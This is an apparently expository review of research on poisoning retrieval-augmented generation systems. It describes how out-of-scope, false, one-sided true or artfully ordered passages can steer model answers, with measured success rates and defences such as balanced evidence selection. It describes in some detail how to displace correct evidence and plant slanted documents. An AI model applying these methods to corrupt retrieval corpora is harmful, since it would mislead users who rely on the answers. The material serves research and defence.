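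### What the models chose

Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the lure rate with each misleading passage alone, then with the correct passage added, averaging over both orders of the two passages.

| Model | Out-of-scope alone | False alone | Out-of-scope plus correct | False plus correct |
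|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 18.3% | 63.7% | 0.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.4% | 70.9% | 0.7% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.6% | 85.4% | 0.8% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.1% | 77.8% | 0.1% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.4% | 77.9% | 0.6% | 20.9% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72.8% | 76.7% | 2.4% | 18.7% |
| Average | 29.3% | 75.4% | 0.9% | 21.0% |

With only the out-of-scope passage, the models chose the lure on 29.3% of the questions they had answered correctly unaided. They kept the correct answer on 56.8% and abstained on 12.2%. With the false passage instead, the lure rate was 75.4%. OLMo 2 was an outlier, following both kinds of passage almost equally often. Without it, the average lure rate falls to 20.6% for out-of-scope passages and barely changes for false ones.

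The averages also hide large differences between kinds of question. The published counts show how often the models answered each kind correctly unaided, and the lure rate tends to be higher where that accuracy was lower.

| Kind of question | Correct unaided | Lure rate, out-of-scope alone | Lure rate, false alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, wrong place | 80% | 7.6% | 37.3% |
| General, wrong time | 49% | 28.0% | 82.5% |
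| Minimum wage, wrong time | 44% | 35.9% | 98.5% |
| Minimum wage, wrong place | 39% | 31.0% | 99.6% |
| Things that share a name | 30% | 73.6% | 94.7% |

Random guessing among the four substantive options would be right 25% of the time, so many of the correct answers about same-named things were probably guesses, which a passage can easily change. Wang and colleagues tested this partly by reordering the options on 200 questions and keeping only those that a model answered correctly in all three orders. The lure rate for out-of-scope passages fell from 27.7% to 17.6%, or to 9.5% without OLMo 2. When a model's correct answer is stable, a true passage about something else seems to change it perhaps one time in ten.

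People use RAG largely for questions that a model can't answer alone, but the lure rate leaves those questions out. Out-of-scope passages probably mislead models more often on them, so the rate likely understates the problem in practice.

### Adding the correct passage

The correct passage almost eliminated the effect of the out-of-scope one because the two don't conflict. Nebraska's minimum wage could have been $4.25 in 1997 and $5.15 in 1998, so the model only has to match the date in the question. But the false passage contradicts the correct one, and neither text shows which to believe.

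When two passages conflict, their order matters. The lure rate was 3.9% when the correct passage came first and 38.1% when the false one did, a difference of 34.2 percentage points that Wang and colleagues call the order effect. RAG systems often list passages by rank, so an attacker whose false passage outranks the correct one may gain a large advantage. The passages came after the question in the prompt, so the first passage was also the closest to the question, and it is unclear which of these caused the effect.

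For out-of-scope passages, the order effect was only 0.9 points (1.4% versus 0.5%) and may be due to chance. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) also saw little effect of order in a test with longer texts. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, they mixed a correct web page with up to 20 outdated ones. GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy stayed between 57.8% and 60.9% whether the correct page came first, in the middle or last. With only 64 questions, though, the test could have missed a small effect.

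### Do models notice the mismatch?

A model might choose an out-of-scope passage because it fails to notice that the passage is about the wrong year or place. Wang and colleagues tested this with 200 of the questions. In separate requests, they asked each model whether a passage applied to the question, regardless of whether it was true. The models judged all the correct passages and 96.0% of the false ones applicable, as they should have, but recognised only 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages as out of scope, even though every passage stated its scope. Gemma 3 recognised 194 of the 200 out-of-scope passages, while Llama 3.1 recognised 65.

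Recognizing that a passage was out of scope helped the models but did not fully protect them. On questions they had answered correctly unaided, they chose the lure 66.1% of the time when they had judged the out-of-scope passage applicable and 20.3% when they had judged it inapplicable. Without OLMo 2, the second figure drops to an average of about 12% across the other five models. Because the judgments and answers came from separate requests, the test can't show whether a model detected the mismatch while answering.

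Larger models can also make scope errors that they detect when asked about scope directly. In *Right Facts, Wrong Rule* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the planted text contains a valid rule that doesn't apply to the question. In one example, the correct answer is Apache 2.0, the software licence that covers most of Android. The planted documents accurately report that a different licence, GPLv2, covers Android's changes to the Linux kernel, and the model answers GPLv2. The three models tested included Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When asked directly whether the rule applied, they correctly said it didn't in 76.2% of the cases in which they had given the attacker's answer.

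### Telling the model to use only applicable passages

An operator could try to close this gap with an instruction. Wang and colleagues told the models to answer only from passages that apply to the question, ignore outside knowledge, and abstain if the applicable passages were missing or in conflict. The table shows the results before and after they added this context-faithful instruction.

| Passages supplied | Correct | Lure | Abstention |
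|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope alone | 56.8% → 7.0% | 29.3% → 15.1% | 12.2% → 77.9% |
| Out-of-scope plus correct | 98.8% → 93.8% | 0.9% → 1.9% | 0.0% → 2.0% |
| False alone | 17.9% → 13.9% | 75.4% → 69.4% | 6.4% → 13.2% |
| False plus correct | 77.1% → 42.3% | 21.0% → 12.6% | 1.7% → 44.5% |

When the models were given only the out-of-scope passage, the instruction halved the lure rate, but it did so by making them abstain. If the question is about 1997 and the only passage is about 1998, no passage applies, and the instruction forbids the model to use what it already knows about 1997. A model that follows the instruction therefore has to abstain, even when it knows the correct answer. The models lost about three and a half correct answers for each lure they avoided.

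This ratio overstates the harm from abstention in ordinary use, because the test covers only questions that the models could already answer. On other questions, abstention would more often replace a wrong answer.

The instruction also lowered accuracy when the correct passage was present, which is harder to defend because following it should still have produced the correct answer. When the out-of-scope passage appeared alongside the correct one, accuracy fell by five points and the lure rate doubled, though from a very low level. With the correct passage alone, accuracy across all 959 questions fell from 98.7% to 91.3%, mostly because the two smaller Qwen models dropped to 77.9% and 81.3%. The instruction changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change caused the damage.

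The instruction also offers little protection against false passages. If the only passage supplied is false but concerns the right date, obeying the instruction means following that passage. An answer that does so would also get a high claim-based faithfulness score.

### How far the results apply

The models in MisleadQA were fairly small and answered without reasoning first, so the best current systems may choose the lure less often. But the evidence for this is weak, and within the Qwen3 family, the largest model chose the lure more often than the smallest.

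Reasoning models still make scope errors. Hu, Singh and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini at high reasoning effort on 144 questions with real web pages. It answered 70.8% correctly from the correct evidence alone. Accuracy fell to 64.6% when they added outdated pages to this evidence, and to 55.6% when they added a mixture of outdated pages and pages that failed some other condition in the question, such as a page about the United States for a question about the whole world. This loss is much larger than one would expect from the 0.9% in MisleadQA. The test was harder than an ordinary search, however, because the researchers chose pages that supported wrong answers. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also found that reasoning models produced longer reasoning and less accurate answers as distracting text became more similar to the question.

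The multiple-choice format could bias the results in either direction. Listing the lure as an option probably raises the lure rate, but listing the correct answer and an option to abstain probably lowers it. In free text, a model could avoid the error by stating that the wage was $5.15 in 1998.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, gave models official advice that had once been correct and tested their free-text answers. On medical questions that the models answered correctly unaided, one outdated document led a small Llama model to answer wrongly in 30% of cases and a small Qwen model in 37%, even though neither was told to trust it. These rates are close to those in MisleadQA, so the multiple-choice format is unlikely to be the main cause.

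They also found that one outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers, but only 12 of its 46 correct legal ones. The paper does not make clear whether GPT-5.5's prompt told it to follow the document, an instruction that roughly doubled the error rate for the two small models. The result shows that outdated text can mislead a strong model with good medical knowledge, but not how often this happens under a neutral prompt.

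MisleadQA's passages are also unusually clear, which probably makes the lure rate too low. Each makes a single claim and states the year, place or person it concerns. In a long document, the date may be pages away from the claim, or missing. Ahmed and colleagues tested the effect of clarity by asking models about the same old advice on two dates, one before the advice changed and one after. Given only the dates, two large models switched to the current answer on 6 and 7 of 50 questions. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, both switched on at least 47. Few real documents include that date, because the people who write advice rarely know when it will expire.

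Because these biases push the estimate in different directions, 29.3% is a poor estimate of the risk in any deployed system. The comparison between passages is more reliable. All six models followed the false passage more often than the out-of-scope one, and the correct passage nearly eliminated the out-of-scope passage's effect in every model.

### Keeping the correct passage out

For an attacker who plants only true out-of-scope passages, then, success depends mainly on whether the correct passage reaches the generator. If *c* is the chance that it does, and the planted passage is retrieved either way, the averages from MisleadQA give

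expected lure rate = *c* × 0.9% + (1 − *c*) × 29.2%

The 29.2% is the lure rate for out-of-scope passages alone, measured on the same slightly smaller set of questions as the 0.9%. The attack almost always fails at *c* = 1, but at *c* = 0 it succeeds on more than a quarter of the questions that the models could answer unaided.

Evidence displacement lowers *c*, and out-of-scope passages are well suited to it because they resemble the question so closely. *Financial Evidence Crowding* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on questions about company filings, using two sets of 30 competing passages that were equally similar to the question. A supporting passage reached the top 10 for 88.3% of questions when the competitors did not conflict with the question's conditions, but for only 73.6% when they did, for example by covering the wrong period or business segment. In the formula,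 this drop doubles the expected lure rate from 4.2% to 8.4%. The two studies used different questions and models, so this only illustrates the size of the effect.

Displacement also happens without an attacker. Zhou and colleagues ran 571 questions against an ordinary index with no planted passages. For 184 of them, the supporting passage ranked between 11th and 100th, too low to reach the generator. In 80 of those cases, removing the passages that conflicted with the question would have brought the supporting passage into the top 10.

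False-content poisoning also works better when it displaces the correct documents. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) reports that PoisonedRAG's success rate dropped significantly when the researchers added those documents back. But a false passage can still mislead a model when a correct one is present, with a lure rate of 21.0% in MisleadQA.

Carefully written true text may also mislead a model without displacing the correct evidence. Fan and colleagues made 4,000 attempts to plant valid but inapplicable rules, using questions that all three of their models answered correctly from unaltered evidence. The models gave the attacker's answer in 47.1% of trials. In a separate sample of 240 attempts, the researchers counted a success only if auditors confirmed that the planted claims were accurate, the rule's limits were visible, and the correct evidence was still in the evidence set.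 The attack success rate was 36.1%. The out-of-scope passages in MisleadQA are plain statements not written to deceive, whereas Fan and colleagues' documents also supply facts that make the rule seem relevant to the question. The 0.9% lure rate is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could achieve with true text.

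## Can a one-sided choice of true facts change an answer?

A few accurate passages per topic, all from one side of a dispute, can be enough to change a model's answer. An out-of-scope passage misleads a model mainly when the passage that directly answers the question is missing. Contested questions, such as whether a country should tax carbon, usually have no such passage. They have arguments on each side, so an attacker only needs to change the proportion of retrieved passages that favor each side.

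### Selective facts in BadRAG

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this idea in *BadRAG*, calling it the selective-fact attack. They gathered real but hostile news articles about a target, such as Donald Trump, and used them to make ten passages, which amounted to 0.04% of a collection of Wikipedia text. They asked 300 open-ended questions about each of three targets, and ChatGPT rated the sentiment of every answer. The table shows the share of negative answers before and after the attack. The third target was the word "Chinese", which the researchers treated as a topic about race.

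| Generator | Donald Trump | TikTok | "Chinese" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.46% → 67.2% | 4.31% → 83.9% | 0.16% → 36.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.22% → 72.0% | 3.01% → 79.2% | 0% → 29.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.03% → 52.5% | 3.27% → 76.1% | 0% → 17.2% |

Favourable articles also worked, raising the share of positive answers about Trump from 23.3% to 88.0% with Claude 3 Opus. Passages written simply to be negative did not work. When the researchers planted them, only 4.19% of GPT-4's answers about Trump were negative. Xue and colleagues think GPT-4 recognised those passages as malicious, but they did not test that explanation.

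These results are weaker evidence about the effect of true text than they first appear. The paper doesn't report checking whether the passages were accurate. Each passage also carried a short, meaningless string that made the retriever return it for questions about the target, and the attacker needed the retriever's parameters to compute that string. A negative answer isn't necessarily wrong, since an accurate answer about a scandal will be negative.

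### The stance-poisoning experiment

Yang, Dong and colleagues addressed these weaknesses in their study of stance poisoning. They planted documents that contained no special strings, had people check a sample of them, and measured which side an answer took rather than its tone.

The study used 210 questions on 42 contested topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control over the counter. The collection held 51,898 documents, most of them on other subjects. It included 1,478 human-written arguments, about 35 per topic, from ProCon, a website that lists the case for and against contested issues. Of these, 738 were in favour and 740 against.

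A language model then used ProCon's material to write 588 new documents, seven for each side of each topic, typically 66 words long. In each trial, the researchers planted documents from one side only.

Two people independently checked 252 of the 588 documents, three for each side of each topic. They assessed whether the source passages supported every verifiable claim and whether the document clearly argued for the intended side. After the researchers reviewed flagged documents and settled disagreements, all 252 passed, which suggests few of the other 336 would have failed. But the source passages were themselves arguments for one side, so the check shows that the documents reported those arguments accurately, not that every claim was true.

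Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, ran a similar attack on 452 controversial questions and put the planted text through an automated fact-checker. The tool could not verify about 70% of sentences, planted or not. Among the rest, it found support for 73% of the planted sentences in one direction of the attack and 79% in the other, compared with 63% of the ordinary sentences. One-sided text can therefore look more reliable than the text around it.

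The main stance-poisoning tests used Claude Opus 4.8 as the generator and gave it five documents per question. The prompt required it to answer directly from those documents, without refusing or calling the evidence insufficient. A system that allowed abstention might have followed the planted documents less often.

### The stance score

Faithfulness scores miss one-sidedness, so Yang and colleagues needed another measure. A separate model, GPT-5 mini, labelled each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. These labels count as +1, 0 and −1, and the stance score *s* is their average:

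*s* = (supporting answers − opposing answers) / all labelled answers

Suppose a system answers ten questions, and five answers support a claim, two oppose it and three are neutral. The score is (5 − 2)/10 = +0.3. If an attack turns two of the neutral answers into supporting ones, the score rises to (7 − 2)/10 = +0.5. Three supporting and seven neutral answers would also give the original +0.3, so the score measures how the answers lean overall but not how divided they are.

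GPT-5 mini's labels seem fairly reliable. They matched the reference labels on 45 of 50 sampled answers. However, one of the researchers had set the reference labels by reviewing another model's suggestions, and all 50 answers came from systems that were not under attack.

### How far the answers moved

The more documents the researchers planted, the further the answers moved towards the planted side.

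| Documents planted per topic | Average share of the topic's arguments | Score, supporting documents planted | Score, opposing documents planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

A score of +0.373 means that supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by 78 among the 209 that counted. Without planted documents, the score was +0.043, a margin of nine answers in 210.

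The smallest attack used two documents per topic. With two supporting documents, the 95% confidence interval ran from +0.014 to +0.215. This excludes zero but includes the starting score of +0.043, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that two supporting documents had any effect. Two opposing documents did lower the score, because their interval, −0.234 to −0.019, lies entirely below the starting score. At every larger share, the intervals for both supporting and opposing documents exclude the starting score.

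Yang and colleagues calculated the percentages in the table by dividing the number of planted documents on each topic by the number of ProCon arguments on that topic, including the planted ones, and then averaging over the 42 topics. If a topic has 30 existing arguments and the attacker adds seven, the share is 7/37, or 18.9%. Across all topics, the same attack added 294 documents to a collection of 51,898, only about 0.6% of the total.

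Planted documents made up a larger share of the evidence set than either figure. At the 18.9% level, the generator's five documents included on average 1.74 planted ones (35%) in the supporting attack and 1.42 (28%) in the opposing attack. The retriever therefore favoured the planted documents. This may be because a language model wrote them. Wu and Saxena cite earlier work suggesting that embedding-based retrievers favour machine-written text.

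The effort an attack takes depends on how much others have written about the topic. Seven short documents are a large share of the evidence when added to 30 existing arguments, but a negligible share when added to thousands of relevant web pages, unless the retriever ranks the seven unusually high.

The researchers repeated the largest attack with four other generators.

| Generator | Supporting documents planted | Opposing documents planted |
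|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.318 | −0.095 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 |

All four models moved in the attacker's direction, though Gemma barely moved towards opposition. Gemma may already have leaned towards support, but the study doesn't report these models' scores without the attack. Such a lean is plausible because in *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked five models about 107 ProCon issues without giving them any arguments, and every model favoured the "pro" side on most issues.

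### Do the arguments themselves change the answer?

A model might agree with one-sided text because it assumes the user does. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, tested this with 132 one-sentence arguments on 30 topics, after checking by hand that they contained no false information. The arguments went directly into the prompt, without retrieval. When a plain list of arguments preceded a yes-or-no question, gpt-oss-120b's agreement with them rose from 13% to 60% of topics. Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 10% to 43%, but Mistral 7B's rose only from 0% to 10%.

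Agreement mostly rose and never fell across the formats and models tested, although most opinions did not change. When Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones about a different question, most of the gain disappeared. A general tendency to agree with the user would not explain that, so the content of the arguments must matter. Varying the number of arguments from three to seven made no consistent difference.

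Leaving out opposing arguments can also change a model's answer. Triedman and Shmatikov gave models human-written arguments for and against an issue in different proportions and made them choose a side. Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, in every trial when it saw only arguments against the law, but in 6.7% of trials when one argument in favour was added. For eight of the nine models, a single opposing argument shifted answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue. An attacker can therefore lose most of the effect if one good counterargument gets into the evidence set.

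The forced choice probably exaggerates these swings, because a model that is almost evenly divided has to pick a side. Models also don't always shift in the direction of the arguments they receive. When Llama 3.1 8B received only arguments against banning TikTok, its support for a ban rose by 12.2 points.

Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a side when the prompt contained no arguments, including in 83.3% of trials on gun control. Its refusals fell sharply when any arguments were added, even balanced ones. Joren and colleagues saw a similar drop in abstention when they added retrieved text to factual questions. A one-sided evidence set may therefore both push a model towards a position and make it more likely to take one at all.

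### Attacks on a whole topic

People ask many related questions about a contested topic, and an attacker may want to influence the answers to all of them. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) edited documents to rank highly for a group of questions about one topic. On a scale from 0 (opposing) to 2 (supporting), answers moved by about 0.5 on average under attack. They moved by about 0.24 between runs with no attack, so roughly half of the measured movement was ordinary variation.

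In a small user study, 54 students asked a RAG system about two topics. Students who used the attacked version ended up more favourable to vegetarianism than those who used the clean one (0.61 versus 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1) and less favourable to colonising space (0.59 versus 0.76). The attack used rewritten documents and added strings, so the study shows that slanted passages can influence readers but doesn't isolate the effect of a one-sided choice of true facts.

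### Balancing the evidence set

The defence proposed by Yang and colleagues doesn't try to identify the planted documents. It limits how many places in the evidence set either side can take, in three steps:

1. A small classifier labels the 20 highest-ranked documents as supporting, opposing or neutral.
2. The software selects the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and the highest-ranked neutral one. If it can't fill a place, it searches down to the 50th document, and then fills any remaining places by rank alone.
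3. It adds a caution to the prompt, which warns the generator that the documents may be unbalanced and asks it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

The classifier labelled about 90% of the planted documents correctly, even though its training data did not include their topics. On a graphics processor, it took 89 milliseconds per question, about 1.5% of the time the generator took to write an answer.

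To separate the effects of selection and the caution, the researchers tested each alone at the two largest shares.

| Attack | No defence | Caution only | Balanced selection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| Supporting, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Opposing, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

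Balanced selection accounted for most of the reduction in lean. The caution alone removed about a third or more of the lean in the supporting attacks, but only about a tenth in the opposing ones. An instruction to weigh both sides can't supply arguments that are missing from the evidence set. Wu and Saxena similarly found that the slant of the passages carried over into the answers even though their prompt told the generator to think critically.

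The full defence also brought the scores closer to zero in the smaller attacks, but at the 6.4% share the improvement could have been due to chance. With the four other generators, scores under the full defence were between +0.045 and +0.063 in the supporting attack and between −0.034 and +0.043 in the opposing one.

Balanced selection reduced the average number of planted documents in the evidence set from 1.74 to 1.18 in the supporting attack and from 1.42 to 0.99 in the opposing one. Because many planted documents still got through, the defence seems to work largely by putting the other side's arguments next to them.

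The defence's weak point is its classifier. For one question about electronic voting machines, two planted documents supported the machines by criticising online voting, but the classifier labelled both as opposing the machines. The final set then contained four supporting documents and no opposing ones, and the number of planted documents in it rose from three to four. An attacker who knew about the defence could exploit such errors, but the study didn't test such an attacker.

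### Varied passages are not balanced passages

Many search systems already try to avoid repetitive results, and an operator might hope that varied passages would also bring in both sides. Yang and colleagues tested this with maximal marginal relevance, a standard method that selects passages one at a time. At each step it takes the passage *p* with the highest value of

λ × sim(*p*, *q*) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity between *p* and any passage already selected)

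where *q* is the question and λ sets how much relevance counts against variety. The table compares this method with balanced selection, without the caution, and with a random choice of five from the top 20. All the results are for the 18.9% share.

| Selection | Supporting attack: score | Planted documents in the set | Opposing attack: score | Planted documents in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | +0.153 | 1.18 | +0.038 | 0.99 |
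| Varied | +0.197 | 1.05 | −0.148 | 0.90 |
| Random | +0.330 | 1.27 | −0.234 | 1.15 |

Varied selection admitted the fewest planted documents, but in the opposing attack it left a clearly larger lean than balanced selection. Two arguments against a policy, one about cost and one about privacy, can have little in common except their conclusion, so a method that rewards variety may select both. In the supporting attack, the difference between balanced and varied selection was small enough to be due to chance. Balanced selection also had the advantage of being able to search down to the 50th document, while the other methods stopped at the 20th.

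Defences that cluster passages by meaning can also miss one-sided evidence, because accurate documents on the right topic may not stand out from the rest.

### When balance is false

A system can have a stance score of zero and still give false answers. Suppose ten yes-or-no questions have known answers, five yes and five no. A system scores zero if it gets all ten right, gets all ten wrong, or answers every question by saying that both sides have a point.

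A fixed quota can also distort an answer when the evidence favours one side. In Wu and Saxena's example, someone asks whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. The unattacked answer describes a safety record based on extensive trials and the monitoring of millions of doses, while the attacked answer focuses on concerns among some experts. An evidence set with two passages on each side would give those concerns the same space as the trials.

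The quota could even help an attacker. The two highest-ranked passages on the less popular side get places even if they rank 49th and 50th, far too low for ordinary retrieval to include them. If almost all honest sources agree, an attacker who plants two passages on the other side could fill both places.

Yang and colleagues avoid this objection by restricting their method to contested questions, which they define as those with no universally accepted answer and with evidence for more than one position. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly includes whether people favour carbon taxes but excludes whether the climate is changing. In that study, 7,434 people in the United States rated answers on 20 contested issues. When an answer gave each side a short paragraph, approval from the two camps differed by less than five percentage points on average.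 These answers lost less than ten points of approval compared with answers that took the reader's side. Most people seem to accept balance as a fair aim on questions of values.

Restricting the defence to contested questions is reasonable in an experiment, where researchers choose the questions. An operator would have to decide which of its users' questions are contested, and the defence has no step for that. Many policy questions also mix values with facts. Whether to tax carbon depends partly on values, but whether a tax reduces emissions is a factual question. A quota applied to the question of whether to tax carbon would also balance the passages about whether the tax reduces emissions.

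Balance can still help when a question has a right answer. In the Ardenol example, the quota would require documents that oppose the claim about adults. If the large adult trial ranked in the top 50, it would probably reach the generator, which could then weigh it against the weaker reports. False balance is a risk mainly when the generator gives both sides equal weight because each has the same number of passages.

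Wu and Saxena define bias as the shift from the answer the system would have given without the attack, so they don't have to choose a neutral point. An answer that strongly endorses the HPV vaccine counts as unbiased if that was the system's original answer. The definition works well in experiments, where researchers can run each question with and without the planted passages. But an operator has only the current collection, which may already contain planted passages.

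The stance-poisoning results can't show which standard the quota meets. The collection held almost equal numbers of arguments for and against, and the unattacked score was already close to zero, so moving the answers towards zero also moved them back to where they started. To distinguish the two standards, researchers would need a collection with lopsided honest evidence, perhaps thirty sound studies on one side and three on the other. If the quota still moved the answers to the middle, it would be creating a slant of its own.

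## Can passages that are each true lead a model to an unsupported conclusion?

Language models often accept a conclusion that none of the texts they are given establishes, even when every text is true. They link the texts into a story and then treat the links as if the texts had stated them. Balancing the evidence between two sides doesn't address this error, because a model can add unsupported links between passages however many each side has.

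The main evidence comes from two papers by a group at the University of Liverpool and its collaborators. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) described the attack in January. In November, Hu, He and colleagues added experiments on why it works and a way to detect it. For each of 14 models, the two papers report the same overall acceptance rate, so the later paper extends the original experiment but does not repeat it.

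### Two conditions

The January paper defines the attack by two conditions. Let *G* be what really happened, *E* the fragments that the reader sees, *H*₁ a false account of events and *H*₀ the true one. Then

P(*e* | *G*) = 1 for every fragment *e* in *E*

P(*H*₁ | *E*) > P(*H*₀ | *E*)

Hu, Huang and colleagues call these conditions local truth and the global lie. Each fragment matches what happened, but a reader of all the fragments finds the false account more probable than the true one. Attacks that spread a false claim over several documents differ because at least some of their text is untrue.

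The November paper keeps local truth but replaces the global lie. The fragments must fail to establish a target claim *h*, and the model must accept it anyway:

*E* ⊭ *h*, and the model accepts *h*

The symbol ⊭ means "does not establish", so the November condition, unlike the January one, does not require the claim to be false. A juror who convicts on a hunch has gone beyond the evidence even if the defendant is guilty, and a model that accepts a true claim because of a few suggestive posts makes the same mistake. The November condition therefore concerns whether the model is faithful to the evidence, rather than whether its conclusion is correct, as in January.

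Fragments that do not establish a claim may still make it very likely, or they may barely bear on it. People often act on likely conclusions, so accepting a claim without proof can be reasonable. A model clearly errs when it accepts a claim that the fragments give little reason to believe, or when it reports a merely likely claim as certain.

### The police officer

In January 2015, two gunmen attacked the Paris office of the satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and killed 12 people. One of the victims was Ahmed Merabet, the police officer in the earlier example of suggestive fragments, who died in the street outside. The experiment's target claim, that Merabet was the first victim, is false because the gunmen had already killed a maintenance worker in the lobby and ten people upstairs.

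The model read seven short posts covering the start of the attack, the officer's presence, a hashtag in his name and finally his death. None gave the times of the other deaths. Hu, He and colleagues think the model mistook Merabet's early appearance in the account for a sign that he was among the first to die. The model accepted the claim in all five runs, and its confidence in its reading of the feed was 0.92 out of 1.

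In a second case, a feed from the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney included a count of 13 people alongside reports about hostages, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages. Three of the five runs accepted this claim, which was enough for a majority. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) puts the true number at 18, with ten customers and eight employees.

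The Merabet case also shows how hard it is to guarantee that each passage is true on its own. According to the January paper, the posts described him as "the first to confront the attackers". That description is hard to reconcile with the record, since the people shot upstairs included a police bodyguard. It is also close to a claim that Merabet was the first to die. Checking each post against the original tweets would not catch the phrase if a tweet contained it.

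### Selecting and ordering

The researchers call their method Generative Montage. A group of language models selects material from real tweets about an event, writes short posts from it and orders them so that the target claim seems to follow. One model rejects posts whose facts it can't trace to the tweets, and no post may present the claim as established. The name comes from film editing, where viewers read different emotions into the same neutral face depending on the shots around it, which is known as the Kuleshov effect.

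Ordering the posts contributes less than the method's name might suggest. On the *Charlie Hebdo* claims, models accepted 77.0% of the targets with the full method and 69.7% without the ordering step. When a single model did all the work in one pass, acceptance fell to 26.8%. A casual attempt to mislead with true fragments may therefore fail much more often than the main results suggest.

### What the models accepted

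The claims come from PHEME, a collection of Twitter conversations about news events. Hu, He and colleagues used six events: the *Charlie Hebdo* attack, the Sydney siege, the Ottawa shooting, the Ferguson protests, the Germanwings crash, and Vladimir Putin's 2015 disappearance from public view. These events supplied 1,090 rumour targets in total.

Each model first read a feed and wrote down its main conclusion, reasons and confidence. The researchers then showed it the target claim and asked it to answer true or false to whether the feed supported the claim. They ran each model five times on each target.

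| Family | Acceptance of the target claim |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4.1 nano 85.5%, GPT-4o mini 83.1%, GPT-4o 77.4%, GPT-4.1 mini 72.7%, GPT-4.1 65.9% |
| Claude | Claude 3 Haiku 91.5%, Claude 3.5 Haiku 76.7%, Claude 4.5 Haiku 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B 55.4%, 7B 67.1%, 14B 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small versions) | 1.5B 71.6%, 7B 79.2%, 14B 76.8% |

Acceptance exceeded 65% in 12 of the 14 models. Claude 4.5 Haiku, the newest model tested, had the lowest rate, and each generation of Claude Haiku had a lower rate than the one before. Size had no consistent effect. The full GPT-4.1 accepted fewer claims than its smaller versions, but the largest Qwen model accepted more than the smallest. Asking two small models to reason step by step raised acceptance by 3.1 and 6.8 percentage points.

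In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, the model reported a confidence of 0.8 or more and then accepted the target claim in at least half of all runs. That confidence refers to the conclusion the model wrote before it saw the target claim, so it shows that the models were confident in their reading of the feed, but not how sure they were of the claim itself.

The 1,090 targets are probably not 1,090 different claims. The benchmark lists 126 targets for the Putin event, but ten of the 14 models have acceptance rates that are, after rounding, whole multiples of one-thirtieth, as they would be if each model judged six claims five times. The same arithmetic for the other five events brings the total to 158 claims, which is also the number Hu, He and colleagues use in a later experiment after removing duplicates. If the models did judge 158 distinct claims, the overall rates are still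 informative, but the rates for the Putin event are based on about six claims.

Tests on three small models suggest that a model is unlikely to accept such claims because it remembers the rumour or tends to agree with whatever it is asked. With an empty feed and an instruction to judge the evidence, the models accepted between 0% and 5.5% of the 158 claims. With the misleading feeds, they accepted 57.2%, 60.3% and 89.0%. Replacing the real names in the same text with fictional ones lowered these rates by at most 1.2 percentage points, so memory of the people and places seems to matter little.

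The exact wording matters much more. When the attack software wrote new feeds from anonymised material and the researchers then restored the real names, acceptance was 23 to 24 points lower than with the original feeds. The rates in the table come from one batch of generated text, and another batch could give quite different rates.

### Five readers are not five witnesses

Asking several models and going with the majority did not catch most such errors in a test by Hu, He and colleagues. They counted a claim as accepted only if at least three of the five runs had accepted it, and 59.6% to 75.0% of the targets still passed, depending on the model family.

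Agreement is good evidence when the people who agree have separate access to the facts. Two pedestrians who saw a crash from opposite pavements can confirm each other's accounts. Two people who read the same newspaper report of it cannot, because if the report misleads one of them it will probably mislead the other. The five runs resemble the newspaper readers. If *r*₁ to *r*₅ are their verdicts and they know nothing about the event beyond the posts, then

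P(*h* | *E*, *r*₁, …, *r*₅) = P(*h* | *E*)

Someone who already knows what the posts contain learns nothing more about the event from the verdicts. The model's training data may have included something about a famous attack, but all five runs used the same model and so had the same information from training.

Voting would not have helped even if the errors had been independent. If each of five readers independently accepts an unsupported claim with probability 0.7, a majority accepts it 84% of the time, because voting strengthens whichever answer is more common. The observed majorities accepted unsupported claims about as often as single runs did on average, which was between 65% and 77% of the time in the four families. This is expected if some claims mislead nearly every run and others mislead almost none.

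The researchers also gave a separate judge model the original feed and all five reports, including their reasons and confidence. The judge accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of the target conclusions, even though it could have checked the posts and found that none gave the order of the deaths. This may be because the reports had already supplied a fluent argument for the conclusion.

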